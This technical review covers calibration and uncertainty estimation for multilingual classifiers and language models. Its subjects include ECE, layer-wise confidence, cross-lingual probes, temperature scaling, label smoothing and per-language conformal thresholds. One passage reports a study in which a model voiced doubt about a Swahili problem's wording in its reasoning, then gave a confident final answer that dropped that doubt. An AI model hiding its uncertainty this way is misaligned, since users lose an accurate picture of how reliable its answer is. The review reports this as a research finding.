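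Probability variance and BALD have a lower ECE, about 8 points in English. Since neither score estimates the chance that a prediction is correct, the lower ECE may only mean that their scaled values happened to lie near the classifier's accuracy.

According to the paper's abstract, dropout gives "more robust calibration" under adverse conditions, but the tables report ECE and ROC-AUC only for Readme++. For the new sources, the evidence is the gain in macro-F1. That gain and a calibration measurement are poor substitutes for each other, because a score's ECE is almost no guide to how well it finds errors. Across scores and folds, the rank correlation between ECE and ROC-AUC lies between −0.17 and 0 in every language.

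The paper also seems to read one of its measures backwards. It treats a lower area under the risk–coverage curve as better, as is usual, and ranks isolation forest first, with 0.72 in Arabic against 0.88 for softmax confidence. But these values look like average accuracies, for which higher is better. They are too high to be average error rates, since the classifier gets only about 17% of the Arabic sentences wrong. The paper's correlations also support this reading, because the area rises with ROC-AUC in all five languages. If the values are accuracies, the overall comparison, which includes this measure, overrates isolation forest and underrates the others.

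For a developer with an mBERT or XLM-R classifier, 20 dropout passes are worth trying when the text will differ from the training data, in English as much as in Catalan. Khallaf and Sharoff saw very similar trends in early experiments with XLM-R. However, they tested only one task with two labels and did not test deep ensembles.

### More labelled data can make the scores worse

Ulmer and colleagues included ensembles and varied the amount of labelled data. Each of their three languages had its own task, training sizes and source of unfamiliar text.

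| Language | Task | Training sentences | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Choosing the intent of a voice command | 10,000, 12,500 or 15,000 | Commands outside the known intents |
| Danish | Finding names in news text | 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 | Tweets |
| Finnish | Tagging parts of speech | 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 | Hospital records, forums, tweets and poetry |

The study compared two families of models. The first was trained from scratch and used recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. The second started from a BERT model pretrained in the language being tested. Both families included a version with Monte Carlo dropout, and the recurrent family also included an ensemble.

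The pretrained models and the ensembles gave the best results overall. In Danish, only the BERT models were visibly better than chance at assigning tweets higher uncertainty than news. The ensemble of recurrent networks was often as accurate as the fine-tuned BERT models, but the single recurrent network with dropout was among the weaker models. The value of dropout seems to depend on the model it is applied to, which is some reason for caution about it.

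More surprisingly, uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar text sometimes got worse as the training set grew, even though more data should reduce model uncertainty. A possible explanation is that extra news text makes a Danish model more confident in general, including on tweets, which that text does not help it interpret. Ulmer and colleagues do not establish the cause.

The results apply only partly to lower-resource languages. Each language has a different task, so comparing Danish with Finnish would mostly compare name-finding with tagging. The smallest English training set still has 10,000 examples, ten times the number of Hindi sentences in Readme++, and the Danish test set has only 109 tweets. The experiment does show that collecting more labels can improve accuracy without improving the scores. A team that adds labelled text in a language should check the scores again on the kind of text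 it expects to receive.

### Confidence from earlier layers

The scores so far use a model's final probabilities, several versions of them, or its final vector. Zhou and colleagues instead use a large language model's earlier layers to estimate confidence in its answer. They had found that most of the models they tested were worse calibrated outside English, and suspected that the problem lay in the last layer, which English-centred training may have shaped the most.

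A language model normally applies its output layer once, to the vector from the last layer, to get a probability for every possible token. The method applies the same output layer to the vector from each earlier layer as well. The answer stays the one that the last layer chose, and only the confidence changes:

confidence at layer ℓ = probability that layer ℓ gives to the final answer

In English, calibration improves with depth and is best at the last layer. In many other languages, it is best earlier, from layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3 and from layer 26 of 32 in Aya, and then gets worse. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the later middle layers represent meaning in a way that languages share, while the last layers specialise towards English output. The layer curves are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

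They turn the observation into three scores:

- **Best layer** uses the single layer with the lowest average ECE over all languages.
- **Good-layers ensemble** averages the probabilities of every layer whose average ECE is lower than the last layer's.
- **LACE** (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble) makes the same choice separately for each language. The full version then adds a correction fitted to that language.

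Suppose LLaMA3 answers a Japanese question with option B, and the last layer gives B a probability of 0.24, while layers 28, 29 and 30 give it 0.55, 0.60 and 0.50. If layer 29 is the best layer, the first score is 0.60. If all three are good layers, the second score is their average, 0.55. If only layers 28 and 29 are chosen using Japanese validation questions, LACE averages those two and gives 0.575 before any correction. These scores don't require retraining or a second pass, because the model already computes all the layers.

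The next table shows the results on held-out MMMLU exam questions, averaged over languages and without the final correction.

| Score | LLaMA3 ECE (%) | LLaMA3 ROC-AUC | Aya ECE (%) | Aya ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4 | 0.64 | 24.4 | 0.68 |
| Best layer | 14.3 | 0.71 | 17.6 | 0.67 |
| Good-layers ensemble | 11.8 | 0.74 | 13.1 | 0.69 |
| LACE | 6.0 | 0.73 | 11.4 | 0.68 |

LLaMA3 improves on both measures. The gain in ROC-AUC is more reliable, given the doubts about this study's ECE figures, and it grows with model size. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, LACE raises ROC-AUC from 0.65 to 0.79.

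For Aya, using earlier layers lowers ECE but does not improve error ranking. On the reading test Belebele, it makes ranking worse, with ROC-AUC falling from 0.73 to 0.70 under LACE. Zhou and colleagues point out that they choose layers by ECE, and that doing so does not necessarily improve ranking. Aya was trained on many languages from the start, so its last layer may have less English bias to correct.

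LACE, which chooses layers for each language, lowers ECE further than the good-layers ensemble does, but it never improves ROC-AUC in these tests. The results differ partly because LACE needs the language of the text and labelled validation questions in that language, whereas the other two scores use one setting for all languages. The main comparison omits the last layer with a separate correction for each language, so it is unclear how much of LACE's advantage in ECE comes from the layers and how much from the labels. A team that only wants to find errors could use the good-layers ensemble, which doesn't need language labels at prediction time.

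The same pattern appears when LLaMA3 writes out its answers. Zhou and colleagues tested the model on MGSM, a set of school maths problems, using a small selector that picks a layer for each text based on the pattern of confidence across layers. The selector isn't told the language. It cut average ECE outside English from 38.4 points to 19.2, about the same as LACE, but raised ECE in English from 14.8 to 20.1, so an application would do better to keep the last layer for English.

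An early layer can also have a low ECE without its confidence separating correct answers from incorrect ones. LLaMA3 answers 18% of the Bengali maths problems correctly, and one version of its confidence has an ECE of 66 points at the last layer and 1.6 at layer 23. A layer that gave every answer a confidence of about 0.18 would have a similarly low ECE. The published comparison of single layers on these problems doesn't include ROC-AUC, which would measure how well layer 23's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

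Researchers could try the same idea on a multilingual encoder by applying the classification layer to earlier vectors. Fine-tuning trains that layer only on the last vector, so it might need retraining for the others.

### A confidence probe trained in one language

LACE depends on labelled examples in each language, which lower-resource languages lack. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) tested whether a score trained on one language would work in others. They trained a probe on French answers and applied it unchanged to English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. The probe takes a learned weighted average of the vectors from all layers and converts it into a probability that the answer is correct. Most of the learned weight is on the middle layers.

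The table shows results for the model Qwen3 8B on short factual questions, using the vector of the answer's last token. The third column compares the French probe with one trained on the test language.

| Test language | ROC-AUC | Difference from own-language probe | ECE (%) | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | – | 12 | 18% |
| Spanish | 0.82 | −0.01 | 20 | 18% |
| Polish | 0.73 | −0.09 | 24 | 16% |
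| English | 0.70 | −0.08 | 22 | 26% |

Error ranking carries over almost perfectly from French to Spanish, a close relative, and less well to Polish and English. Across all their tests, Kyriakou and colleagues find that ranking declines fairly steadily with distance from the training language, while calibration changes less predictably. They suggest that ranking worsens when vectors shift between languages, and calibration worsens when the model's accuracy changes. The Spanish result doesn't fit this explanation of calibration, because ECE is 8 points higher than in French even though accuracy is exactly the same.

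The French probe works worse in English than in Spanish, even though English dominates the training of most language models. When a score is learned from labelled examples, a language's similarity to the language of those examples can matter more than its amount of pretraining text.

All six languages have plenty of text available, so we can't tell from this study how well the probe would work in Swahili or Yoruba. Datta and colleagues' English-trained detectors did poorly in Urdu, which is a reason for caution. Labels in a related language, such as Indonesian for Javanese, might work better than English labels alone, but neither study tested that.

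### Reasoning in English

Large language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the language they reason in matters. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine uncertainty methods across 22 high-, medium- and low-resource languages. The models answered multiple-choice questions from two human-curated datasets. In one condition, they received the question in the lower-resource language but were instructed to reason in English.

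This change of prompt substantially improved the uncertainty estimates and closed the gap between low- and high-resource languages. Alfarano and colleagues infer that the models mostly understand the questions but struggle to produce text in a lower-resource language. That would help applications, since changing a prompt takes far less compute than more pretraining. The inference also agrees with Yao and colleagues' finding that translating requests into English nearly removed the gap in automatic answers.

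Accuracy may explain part of the effect. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models' accuracy was also more even across languages when they reasoned in English. The benefit was much larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, than on school maths. A model that solves more of the problem may give clearer signals about the rest, which could improve its uncertainty estimates as well as its answers.

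Models sometimes misread a problem, which complicates the claim that understanding is intact. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) examined maths problems that reasoning models had misunderstood. In a Swahili example, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure about the wording and weighed several readings, but its final response presented a solution without mentioning the doubt. A score computed from the final response alone could therefore miss a warning in the reasoning.

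The best method also depends on model size. Alfarano and colleagues found that scores based on the model's probabilities work best in smaller models, while confidence stated in the model's output works better in larger ones. Zhou and colleagues' results for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 partly match this. They compared four scores on written answers to short factual questions (MKQA) and to the maths problems.

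| ECE (%) | Factual, English | Factual, other languages | Maths, English | Maths, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 13.5 | 33.9 | 18.9 | 42.9 |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 10.6 | 34.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether the answer is true | 19.2 | 31.7 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Confidence that the model states itself | 26.9 | 41.1 | 12.8 | 23.8 |

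Stated confidence is the worst of the four scores on factual questions, as expected for a small model, but on maths it beats both scores based on the answer's own tokens. Asking the model whether its answer is true gives the lowest ECE outside English on both tasks, and on maths it nearly removes the difference between languages. It requires one more prompt per answer. These figures measure calibration, so they don't show which score would rank the errors best.

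## Can softmax confidence be recalibrated for a lower-resource language?

Recalibration can remove much of the overconfidence that multilingual classifiers show outside English, often without labelled data in the target language. It does much less to improve how well confidence scores rank correct predictions above errors. The most common method cannot change this ranking when there are only two labels, and some others can make it worse.

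### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(zₙ / T))

The Swahili review in the first section had logits of 4, 1 and 0, which gave "positive" a confidence of 0.94. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials, about 7.39, 1.65 and 1, add up to 10.04, so the probabilities are 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the confidence to 0.997. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that a higher temperature always makes a classifier's probabilities more even.

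An application that receives only probabilities can still use temperature scaling. At a temperature of 2, it takes the square root of each probability and divides each root by the sum of the roots, which gives the same 0.74.

Developers fit the temperature on labelled examples held back from training, usually by choosing the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for example, searches 311 values between 0.1 and 50 using at most 300 questions. A few hundred examples can be enough because the temperature is a single number.

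Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the chosen label and the accuracy never change. With two labels, the order of the answers doesn't change either, because confidence depends only on the gap between the logits:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−|gap| / T))

An answer with a larger gap has higher confidence at any temperature, so temperature scaling does not change ROC-AUC or AURC. A developer could get the same decisions by moving the threshold. At a temperature of 2, a threshold of 0.75 accepts the same answers that a threshold of 0.9 accepted before scaling.

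With three or more labels, changing the temperature can change which of two texts has the higher confidence. For example, a text with logits of 1, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.58 at a temperature of 1, and a text with logits of 3, 2.9 and 0 has 0.51. At a temperature of 3, the first has 0.41 and the second has 0.43. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an equivalent example and concludes that such swaps can improve selective prediction for only a tiny share of inputs. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) tries to use these swaps by choosing the temperature with the best AURC instead of the lowest loss. This cannot help when there are two labels, because temperature then has no effect on the ranking.

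### When an English temperature doesn't fit

Labelled data is scarce in many languages, so developers often fit the softmax temperature on English data. This corrects oversized logits, which affect every language, but it doesn't account for the extra errors the classifier makes in lower-resource languages.

Suppose a two-label classifier always produces a logit gap of 4 in both English and Swahili, which gives a confidence of 0.98. It is right 90% of the time in English and 75% of the time in Swahili. A confidence of 0.90 requires a gap of 2.2, so the best temperature for English is about 1.8. A confidence of 0.75 requires a gap of 1.1, so the best temperature for Swahili is about 3.6. With the English temperature, confidence in Swahili falls only to 0.90, which is still 15 points too high.

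The English temperature can also be too large. When Du and colleagues fitted temperatures for 25 decision models, using 500 labelled items in each language lowered ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%, but reusing the English temperature left the models underconfident by 2.1 points. This is surprising because, before scaling, their mean confidence on parallel English items was only 0.4 points above their accuracy. One possible reason is that cross-entropy loss penalises very confident errors heavily, so a few of them can raise the fitted temperature enough to bring average confidence below accuracy. For the two models built on Qwen3.5, no single temperature helped.

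### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes training instead of correcting a finished classifier. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 for the correct label. In the version Ahuja and colleagues used, smoothing lowers this target to 1 − α and divides α equally among the other labels. With three labels and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

Label smoothing removes the incentive to keep enlarging the logits. With smoothed targets of 0.90 for the correct label and 0.05 for each of the other two, the loss is lowest, at 0.39, when the predicted probabilities match the targets. The correct label's logit then exceeds each of the others by ln(0.90 / 0.05), or about 2.9. If the correct label gets 0.998 and the others 0.001 each, the loss rises to 0.69.

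Smoothing can harm error ranking, however. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) found that stronger smoothing made selective prediction worse in image models. To meet a target error rate of 1% on ImageNet, a large photo collection, the smoothed classifiers had to abstain on almost every image. The multilingual studies below measure smoothing's effect on calibration but not on ranking, so it is unclear whether smoothing also harms ranking in text classifiers.

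### Results on XNLI and XCOPA

Ahuja and colleagues tested both methods on their English-trained classifiers, separately and together. They also used labelled data in the target language, either to fit the temperature or to continue fine-tuning the whole classifier. The table shows the results for XLM-R on XNLI, with up to 2,500 labelled examples per target language.

| Remedy | Labels in the target language? | Average ECE outside English (%) | Highest ECE (%) |
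|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 13.34 | 19.07 |
| English temperature | No | 6.74 | 11.81 |
| Smoothing | No | 6.93 | 12.10 |
| Smoothing and English temperature | No | 4.89 | 9.35 |
| Target-language temperature | Yes | 5.41 | 9.70 |
| Smoothing and target-language temperature | Yes | 4.05 | 4.64 |
| Further fine-tuning | Yes | 7.67 | 9.23 |
| Smoothing and further fine-tuning | Yes | 4.36 | 5.73 |

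A temperature fitted on English data halves the average calibration error without any target-language labels. It helps English even more, cutting ECE from 7.3 to 2.0 points, so the other languages go from less than twice the English error to more than three times. Šuppa and Kopčan cite this and later research as evidence that English temperatures transfer poorly. The relative gap between languages does widen, but confidence scores outside English still become much more accurate.

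Adding smoothing to the English temperature lowers average ECE outside English to 4.89 points but doubles ECE in English, to 4.1. On the paraphrase test PAWS-X, the same combination left XLM-R slightly worse calibrated outside English than no correction did, with an ECE of 4.44 points rather than 4.28. Adding more correction can make calibration worse, especially when the original error is small.

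Target-language labels help most in the worst-calibrated language. With smoothing, they cut the highest ECE from 9.35 to 4.64 points but lowered the average by less than one point. On XNLI, about 500 examples per language were enough to fit a good temperature.

On XCOPA, a test of cause-and-effect reasoning, temperature scaling reduced calibration error much less than label smoothing did. XLM-R's average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 20.07 points to 15.95 with a temperature fitted on English data, and to 16.02 with temperatures fitted on target-language data. Label smoothing alone reduced it to 5.47, and label smoothing with target-language temperatures reduced it to 4.06.

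This failure is odd because a high enough temperature can lower confidence on a two-label task to 0.5, and XLM-R was right on 74% of the questions. The fitted temperatures were probably too low. Ahuja and colleagues give the number of English training examples as 400 in one place and 500 in another, and the difference equals the size of the validation set used for fitting. If the classifier had already trained on those 100 questions, it would do unusually well on them and their translations, so high confidence would look justified. The fitting procedure may also have stopped too early. On XNLI, mBERT's highest ECE was still 29.8 points after target-language fitting.

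Ahuja and colleagues recommend smoothing with further fine-tuning when a developer can collect a reasonable amount of target-language data. With very little data, they suggest smoothing and a temperature fitted to the target language, since fitting one number is less likely to overfit than changing the whole network.

The accuracy figures support this advice. Further fine-tuning raised XLM-R's accuracy on XNLI from 74.9% to 79.4%, but on XCOPA, with only 100 examples per language, it lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 67.2%. The calibration results are more mixed, since fitting a temperature worked slightly better for XLM-R and fine-tuning worked better for mBERT. A low ECE can also be misleading, as mBERT reached an ECE of 3.5 points on XCOPA while answering only 53% of two-option questions correctly.

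### More flexible corrections

Jiang and colleagues compared temperature scaling with three methods that can change the scores in more complicated ways:

- Histogram binning sorts probabilities into bins and replaces all those in a bin with the share of held-out cases in which the label was correct.
- Beta calibration fits a smooth curve with a few parameters that converts the old probabilities into new ones.
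- Gaussian-process calibration learns a flexible curve that adjusts each logit before the softmax.

They fitted all four on English data only. The next table shows the results for the large XLM-R on XNLI, with the study's seven other languages averaged together.

| ECE (%) | English, full training set | Other languages, full training set | English, 1,000 examples | Other languages, 1,000 examples |
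|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 6.6 | 11.9 | 22.0 | 29.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.5 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 11.7 |
| Histogram binning | 3.9 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 8.2 |
| Beta calibration | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 9.5 |
| Gaussian process | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 7.7 |

With the full training set, the four recalibration methods do about equally well outside English. With 1,000 training examples, the more flexible methods do better than temperature scaling. Histogram binning almost eliminates expected calibration error (ECE) in English, but its ECE is more than five times as high in the other languages.

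Jiang and colleagues conclude from all their tasks that temperature scaling and the Gaussian process usually perform best or nearly best, and that temperature scaling has a small advantage in languages distant from English. The XNLI classifier trained on 1,000 examples is an exception, since its ECE in Hindi is 14.5 points with temperature scaling and 9.7 with the Gaussian process.

A temperature fitted on English can also fail almost completely in another language. In the event-extraction task ACE, it cut XLM-R's ECE for finding the relevant words in Arabic only from 67.4 points to 62.4. In the similar task BETTER, it cut ECE from 57.3 to 8.3. A developer would have needed labelled Arabic text to know whether the temperature had worked.

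Histogram binning has a further drawback for selective prediction, because it gives every prediction in a bin the same probability, so they can no longer be ranked. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), a version of the method gave the best calibration overall but lowered ROC-AUC in most cases.

### Training on translated examples

Machine translation can supply some of the variety that English training data lacks. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, using models that answer questions about a passage. The task differs from text classification, but mBERT and XLM-R handle it similarly, by scoring each position in the passage as the possible start or end of the answer.

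The researchers translated 9,929 English examples into Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Vietnamese, giving 59,574 examples including the originals. They compared this set with an English-only set of the same size and with a mixed set in which every language had different examples. The test set, XQuAD, has parallel questions in 12 languages, including English.

| Training data | Examples | mBERT's average ECE (%) | XLM-R's average ECE (%) | mBERT's ECE in English (%) |
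|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,929 | 17.8 | 13.3 | 9.9 |
| More English | 59,574 | 12.2 | 11.8 | 3.7 |
| English and its translations | 59,574 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 10.9 |
| Different examples in each language | 59,574 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 10.5 |

The three larger sets are the same size, so the difference between them comes from the languages, not the amount of data. Translation lowered average ECE far more than extra English did, although extra English was much better for calibration in English. Calibration also improved in Russian, Romanian and Turkish, which were not among the translations.

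Adding translations helped two models that generate their answers only slightly, lowering ECE from 24.1 to 22.4 points for mT5 and from 33.0 to 32.4 for mBART. The languages tested also have good translation systems. A language with little text may have a poor one, and the experiment doesn't show how well noisy translations would work.

A mixed-language set is also useful for fitting a temperature. Yang and colleagues compared temperatures fitted on 10,600 English validation examples with temperatures fitted on about 3,000 examples in seven languages. For mBART, average ECE fell from 22.6 points to 15.1 with the English set and to 10.2 with the mixed one. For mBERT, the two sets gave similar average ECEs of 6.3 and 5.9. On a separate test, the mixed-language temperature also helped in Swahili and Korean, which were not in the set. A developer without Swahili labels could therefore try fitting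 a temperature on several other languages instead of English alone.

Large language models can use a few labelled examples without retraining. When Yang and colleagues put the two most similar target-language examples into the prompt of a Llama 2 chat model, the share of Swahili responses that contained the correct answer rose from 7% to 45%, and ECE fell from 45.6 to 27.7 points. But ECE rose from 10.8 to 16.0 in English and from 12.4 to 24.0 in Russian, so better answers did not always come with better calibration.

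### Smoothing during instruction tuning

Instruction tuning can make language models more confident in languages missing from the tuning data. Huang and colleagues found that label smoothing largely prevents this without any data from lower-resource languages. They tuned three models on each of two datasets, with and without label smoothing at a strength of 0.1, and averaged the results over the 42 languages of GlobalMMLU.

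| Model and tuning data | ECE before tuning (%) | ECE after ordinary tuning (%) | ECE after smoothed tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | 5.1 | 31.7 | 4.4 |
| Gemma2-2B, Tulu3Mixture | 5.1 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B, OpenHermes | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu3Mixture | 4.1 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenHermes | 2.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu3Mixture | 2.3 | 7.3 | 3.8 |

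At this strength, smoothing never lowered average accuracy by more than 0.2 points. In Yoruba, it reduced overconfidence without changing accuracy. The gains were smaller on MMLU-ProX, where questions have up to ten options. For Llama tuned on OpenHermes, smoothing lowered ECE only from 15.9 to 15.3 points. Smoothing has to happen during tuning, so a company that buys access to a finished model can't use it.

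### Merging a language update with a task update

A developer may have plenty of unlabelled text in a language but no labelled examples. Ha, Le and Tran-Truong (2026), in *DeltaMerge-LowRes*, tested a way to use such text with the base version of XLM-R. They trained one copy of the model on unlabelled text in the target language (about 25 million tokens for Swahili, 15 million for Hausa and 5 million for Yoruba). They trained another copy to sort news by topic, using 256 labelled English articles. They then subtracted the original weights from each copy to get a language update and a task update, merged the two updates, and added the result to the original model.

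The best merging rule for calibration kept only the 20% of weights that the two updates changed most. The table compares it with using the task update alone.

| | Hausa | Swahili | Yoruba | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, task update alone (%) | 15.1 | 9.0 | 17.4 | 13.8 |
| ECE, merged (%) | 8.8 | 6.0 | 11.8 | 8.9 |
| Accuracy, task update alone (%) | 63.3 | 72.8 | 57.5 | 64.5 |
| Accuracy, merged (%) | 64.6 | 70.8 | 57.1 | 64.2 |

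These are among the few results on remedies for languages with as little pretraining text as Hausa, but they do not show that the language update was responsible. The merging rule discards most of the weight changes and gives the task update a weight below 1, and this alone may shrink the logits as a higher temperature would. Ha and colleagues did not compare merging with temperature scaling or with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

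The English articles have four topics, but the African news in the test also covers health, religion and entertainment. The classifier cannot predict these additional topics, so every article on them counts as an error. Part of the improvement may therefore be lower confidence on those articles.

### Requirements and likely effects

The next table shows what each remedy requires and which of the three failures described in the first section it can repair. "Untested" means the multilingual studies above did not measure the effect.

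| Remedy | What it needs | Scores too high | Poor error ranking | Correct answers below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English temperature | Held-out English labels | Often reduces the error | Almost no effect | Usually more of them |
| Target-language temperature | About 500 target labels on XNLI | Usually reduces it further | Almost no effect | Fewer only if scores were too low |
| Histogram binning | Held-out labels | Reduces it, but less reliably outside English | Can make it worse | Depends on the new scores |
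| Beta or Gaussian-process calibration | Held-out labels | Reduces it | Untested | Depends on the new scores |
| Label smoothing | Retraining, but no target labels | Reduces it | Worse in image models | Untested |
| Further fine-tuning | Target labels and retraining | Reduces it | May help, but untested | May help if accuracy rises |
| Translated training examples | A translation system and retraining | Large gain for encoders | Untested | Untested |
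| Merged updates | Unlabelled target text, English labels and two training runs | Reduced it in three languages | Untested | Untested |

Poor ranking is the hardest of these failures to repair. In Du and colleagues' decision models, ROC-AUC averages 0.89 in English and 0.87 in the other languages. On the items available in Tamil, it falls from 0.90 in English to 0.85 in Tamil. Temperature scaling recovers almost none of that loss. Further fine-tuning and translated examples could help because they change how the classifier processes the text, but researchers need to report ROC-AUC before and after to show that these methods improve ranking.

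Lowering the scores also sends more correct answers to a person, as in the invented Language A example. If the scores are too low, as LLaMA3's are in Japanese, a temperature below 1 can let more correct answers through.

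## How should a confidence threshold be set for many languages?

A developer should set the threshold separately for each language, using labelled text from the traffic the classifier will receive. This can bring every language close to a common reliability target without retraining the model. Service will still differ between languages, because meeting the target where the classifier is weak means sending much more text to a person.

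One way to choose the thresholds is conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate labels for each text. The developer decides how often the set should contain the true label, and the method finds a threshold that achieves that rate.

### How split conformal prediction works

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The developer sets aside n labelled examples that the classifier did not see in training. These form the calibration set, and each gets a score:

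score = 1 − probability that the classifier gives to the true label

A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position k:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the error level, the share of texts whose label set may miss the true label. If q is the score at position k, the label set for a new text contains every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

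Suppose a developer has 99 labelled Swahili reviews and accepts an error level of 10%. Then k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.20. The Swahili review from the first section, with probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, gets only "positive". A review with 0.62 for positive, 0.05 for neutral and 0.33 for negative gets both "positive" and "negative".

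The guarantee holds if the new review and the 99 calibration reviews come from the same source in random order. When all 100 scores are ranked, the new review's score is then equally likely to take any position. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains its true label.

This argument requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the 100 reviews is equally likely. Random draws from one stream of reviews satisfy it, but last year's reviews and this year's may not. The probabilities don't have to be calibrated. A poor classifier still reaches 90% set coverage, but only with sets so large that we learn little about the text from them.

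An application can use the sets for selective prediction by acting only when a set holds exactly one label. If the cut-off is above 0.5, no set can hold two labels, and the rule is the same as an ordinary threshold on softmax confidence. Below 0.5, a set can also include the runner-up label. Lowering the cut-off then mostly adds labels to sets that had one, so the application defers more text, whereas lowering an ordinary threshold makes it defer less.

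### Why a pooled threshold guarantees only the average

The simplest choice for a multilingual classifier is to pool the calibration examples from all languages and compute one cut-off. The coverage guarantee then applies to the mixture of languages rather than to each language. In an extreme example from Angelopoulos and Bates, prediction sets achieve the promised 90% coverage by always containing the true label for 90% of people and never containing it for the other 10%.

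Even the average holds only while the mix of groups stays the same. If the neglected group grew to 30% of the traffic, set coverage would fall to 70%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure on exam questions grouped by subject and difficulty. After a moderate change in the mix of groups, a single threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials.

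The remedy is to run the same procedure separately in each language. The cut-off for Somali text then comes from Somali examples alone, so the 90% guarantee applies within Somali.

### African news and tweets

*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026) compares the two approaches on MasakhaNEWS, a dataset of news in 16 languages labeled with seven topics, and AfriSenti, a dataset of tweets labeled positive, neutral or negative. AfriSenti has training data in 12 languages and only development and test data in two more, Oromo and Tigrinya.

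Their classifier is much simpler than a multilingual encoder. It applies logistic regression to weighted counts of words and short character sequences, and trains in under four minutes on one processor core. It labels 87.6% of news articles and 62.9% of tweets correctly. The researchers randomly split each language's held-out data into calibration and evaluation halves, and repeated this 30 times with an error level of 10%.

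With a pooled threshold, set coverage was 90% overall on both datasets, but it varied by language. In the news data, it was only 77.5% in Somali, 83.7% in Tigrinya and 86.8% in Swahili, while Nigerian Pidgin reached 96.4%. In the tweet data, seven of the 12 trained languages fell more than two points short of the target. According to the paper, languages with many calibration examples and confident predictions dominate the pooled threshold, which makes it too permissive for the others.

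Per-language thresholds brought every news language to between 89.1% and 91.0%. They raised the share of Somali articles deferred from 9.5% to 42.9%. The published rates imply the following outcomes for 1,000 Somali articles.

| Per 1,000 Somali articles | Pooled threshold | Somali threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled automatically, correct | 719 | 539 |
| Labelled automatically, wrong | 186 | 32 |
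| Sent to a person | 95 | 429 |

A person receives 334 more articles. In exchange, 154 fewer articles get a wrong label, and 180 fewer get a correct one automatically.

Per-language thresholds defer 26.4% of Tigrinya news and 16.5% of Swahili news to review, but under 5% of Amharic news. Yet they defer 84.7% of Amharic tweets, so the threshold and the review budget have to match the task as well as the language. Total deferral changes by only a few percentage points, rising from 6.6% to 10.1% on news and falling from 59.4% to 58.4% on tweets, because much of the review effort moves between languages.

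### A limit on all traffic

The conformal guarantee limits wrong automatic labels as a share of all texts, including those that a person handles. It does not limit selective error, which is the share of automatic labels that are wrong. The paper's abstract describes the guarantee as a limit on selective error, but the proof covers only wrong automatic labels as a share of all texts.

With the pooled threshold, set coverage was 77.5% and 81.2% in the two languages the classifier had never seen. In Oromo, one of the two, the classifier labelled 9.3% of tweets automatically, and only 33.8% of those labels were correct, about the same as guessing among three labels. Wrong automatic labels still made up only about 6% of all Oromo tweets, so an application could meet the 10% limit even with two thirds of its automatic labels wrong.

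Thresholds fitted to these languages deferred 96.8% of Oromo tweets and 95.0% of Tigrinya tweets. Deferring is right when the classifier can't interpret the text, but it leaves people to label almost all the tweets. The guarantee would still hold even if all the remaining automatic labels were wrong.

In Somali, the guarantee is stricter than the 10% limit requires. With the Somali threshold, only 3.2% of all articles get a wrong automatic label. About 10% of the sets miss the true label, but most of those sets are empty or hold several labels, so their articles go to a person. A developer who needs only the 10% limit could defer fewer Somali articles.

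### Equal set coverage can mean less equal automation

Yao and colleagues applied Vangala and Navya's method to gpt-6-luna's answers to 150 MASSIVE requests per language, with a 90% target for set coverage. They calibrated on half of the requests, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over 200 random splits. The pooled threshold missed the target in 16 of 51 languages. Per-language thresholds raised coverage to at least 91% in every language.

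| gpt-6-luna | Set coverage, pooled | Set coverage, per language | Handled share, pooled | Handled share, per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 91% | 53% | 56% |
| Swahili | 87% | 95% | 27% | 7% |
| Javanese | 86% | 96% | 22% | 5% |
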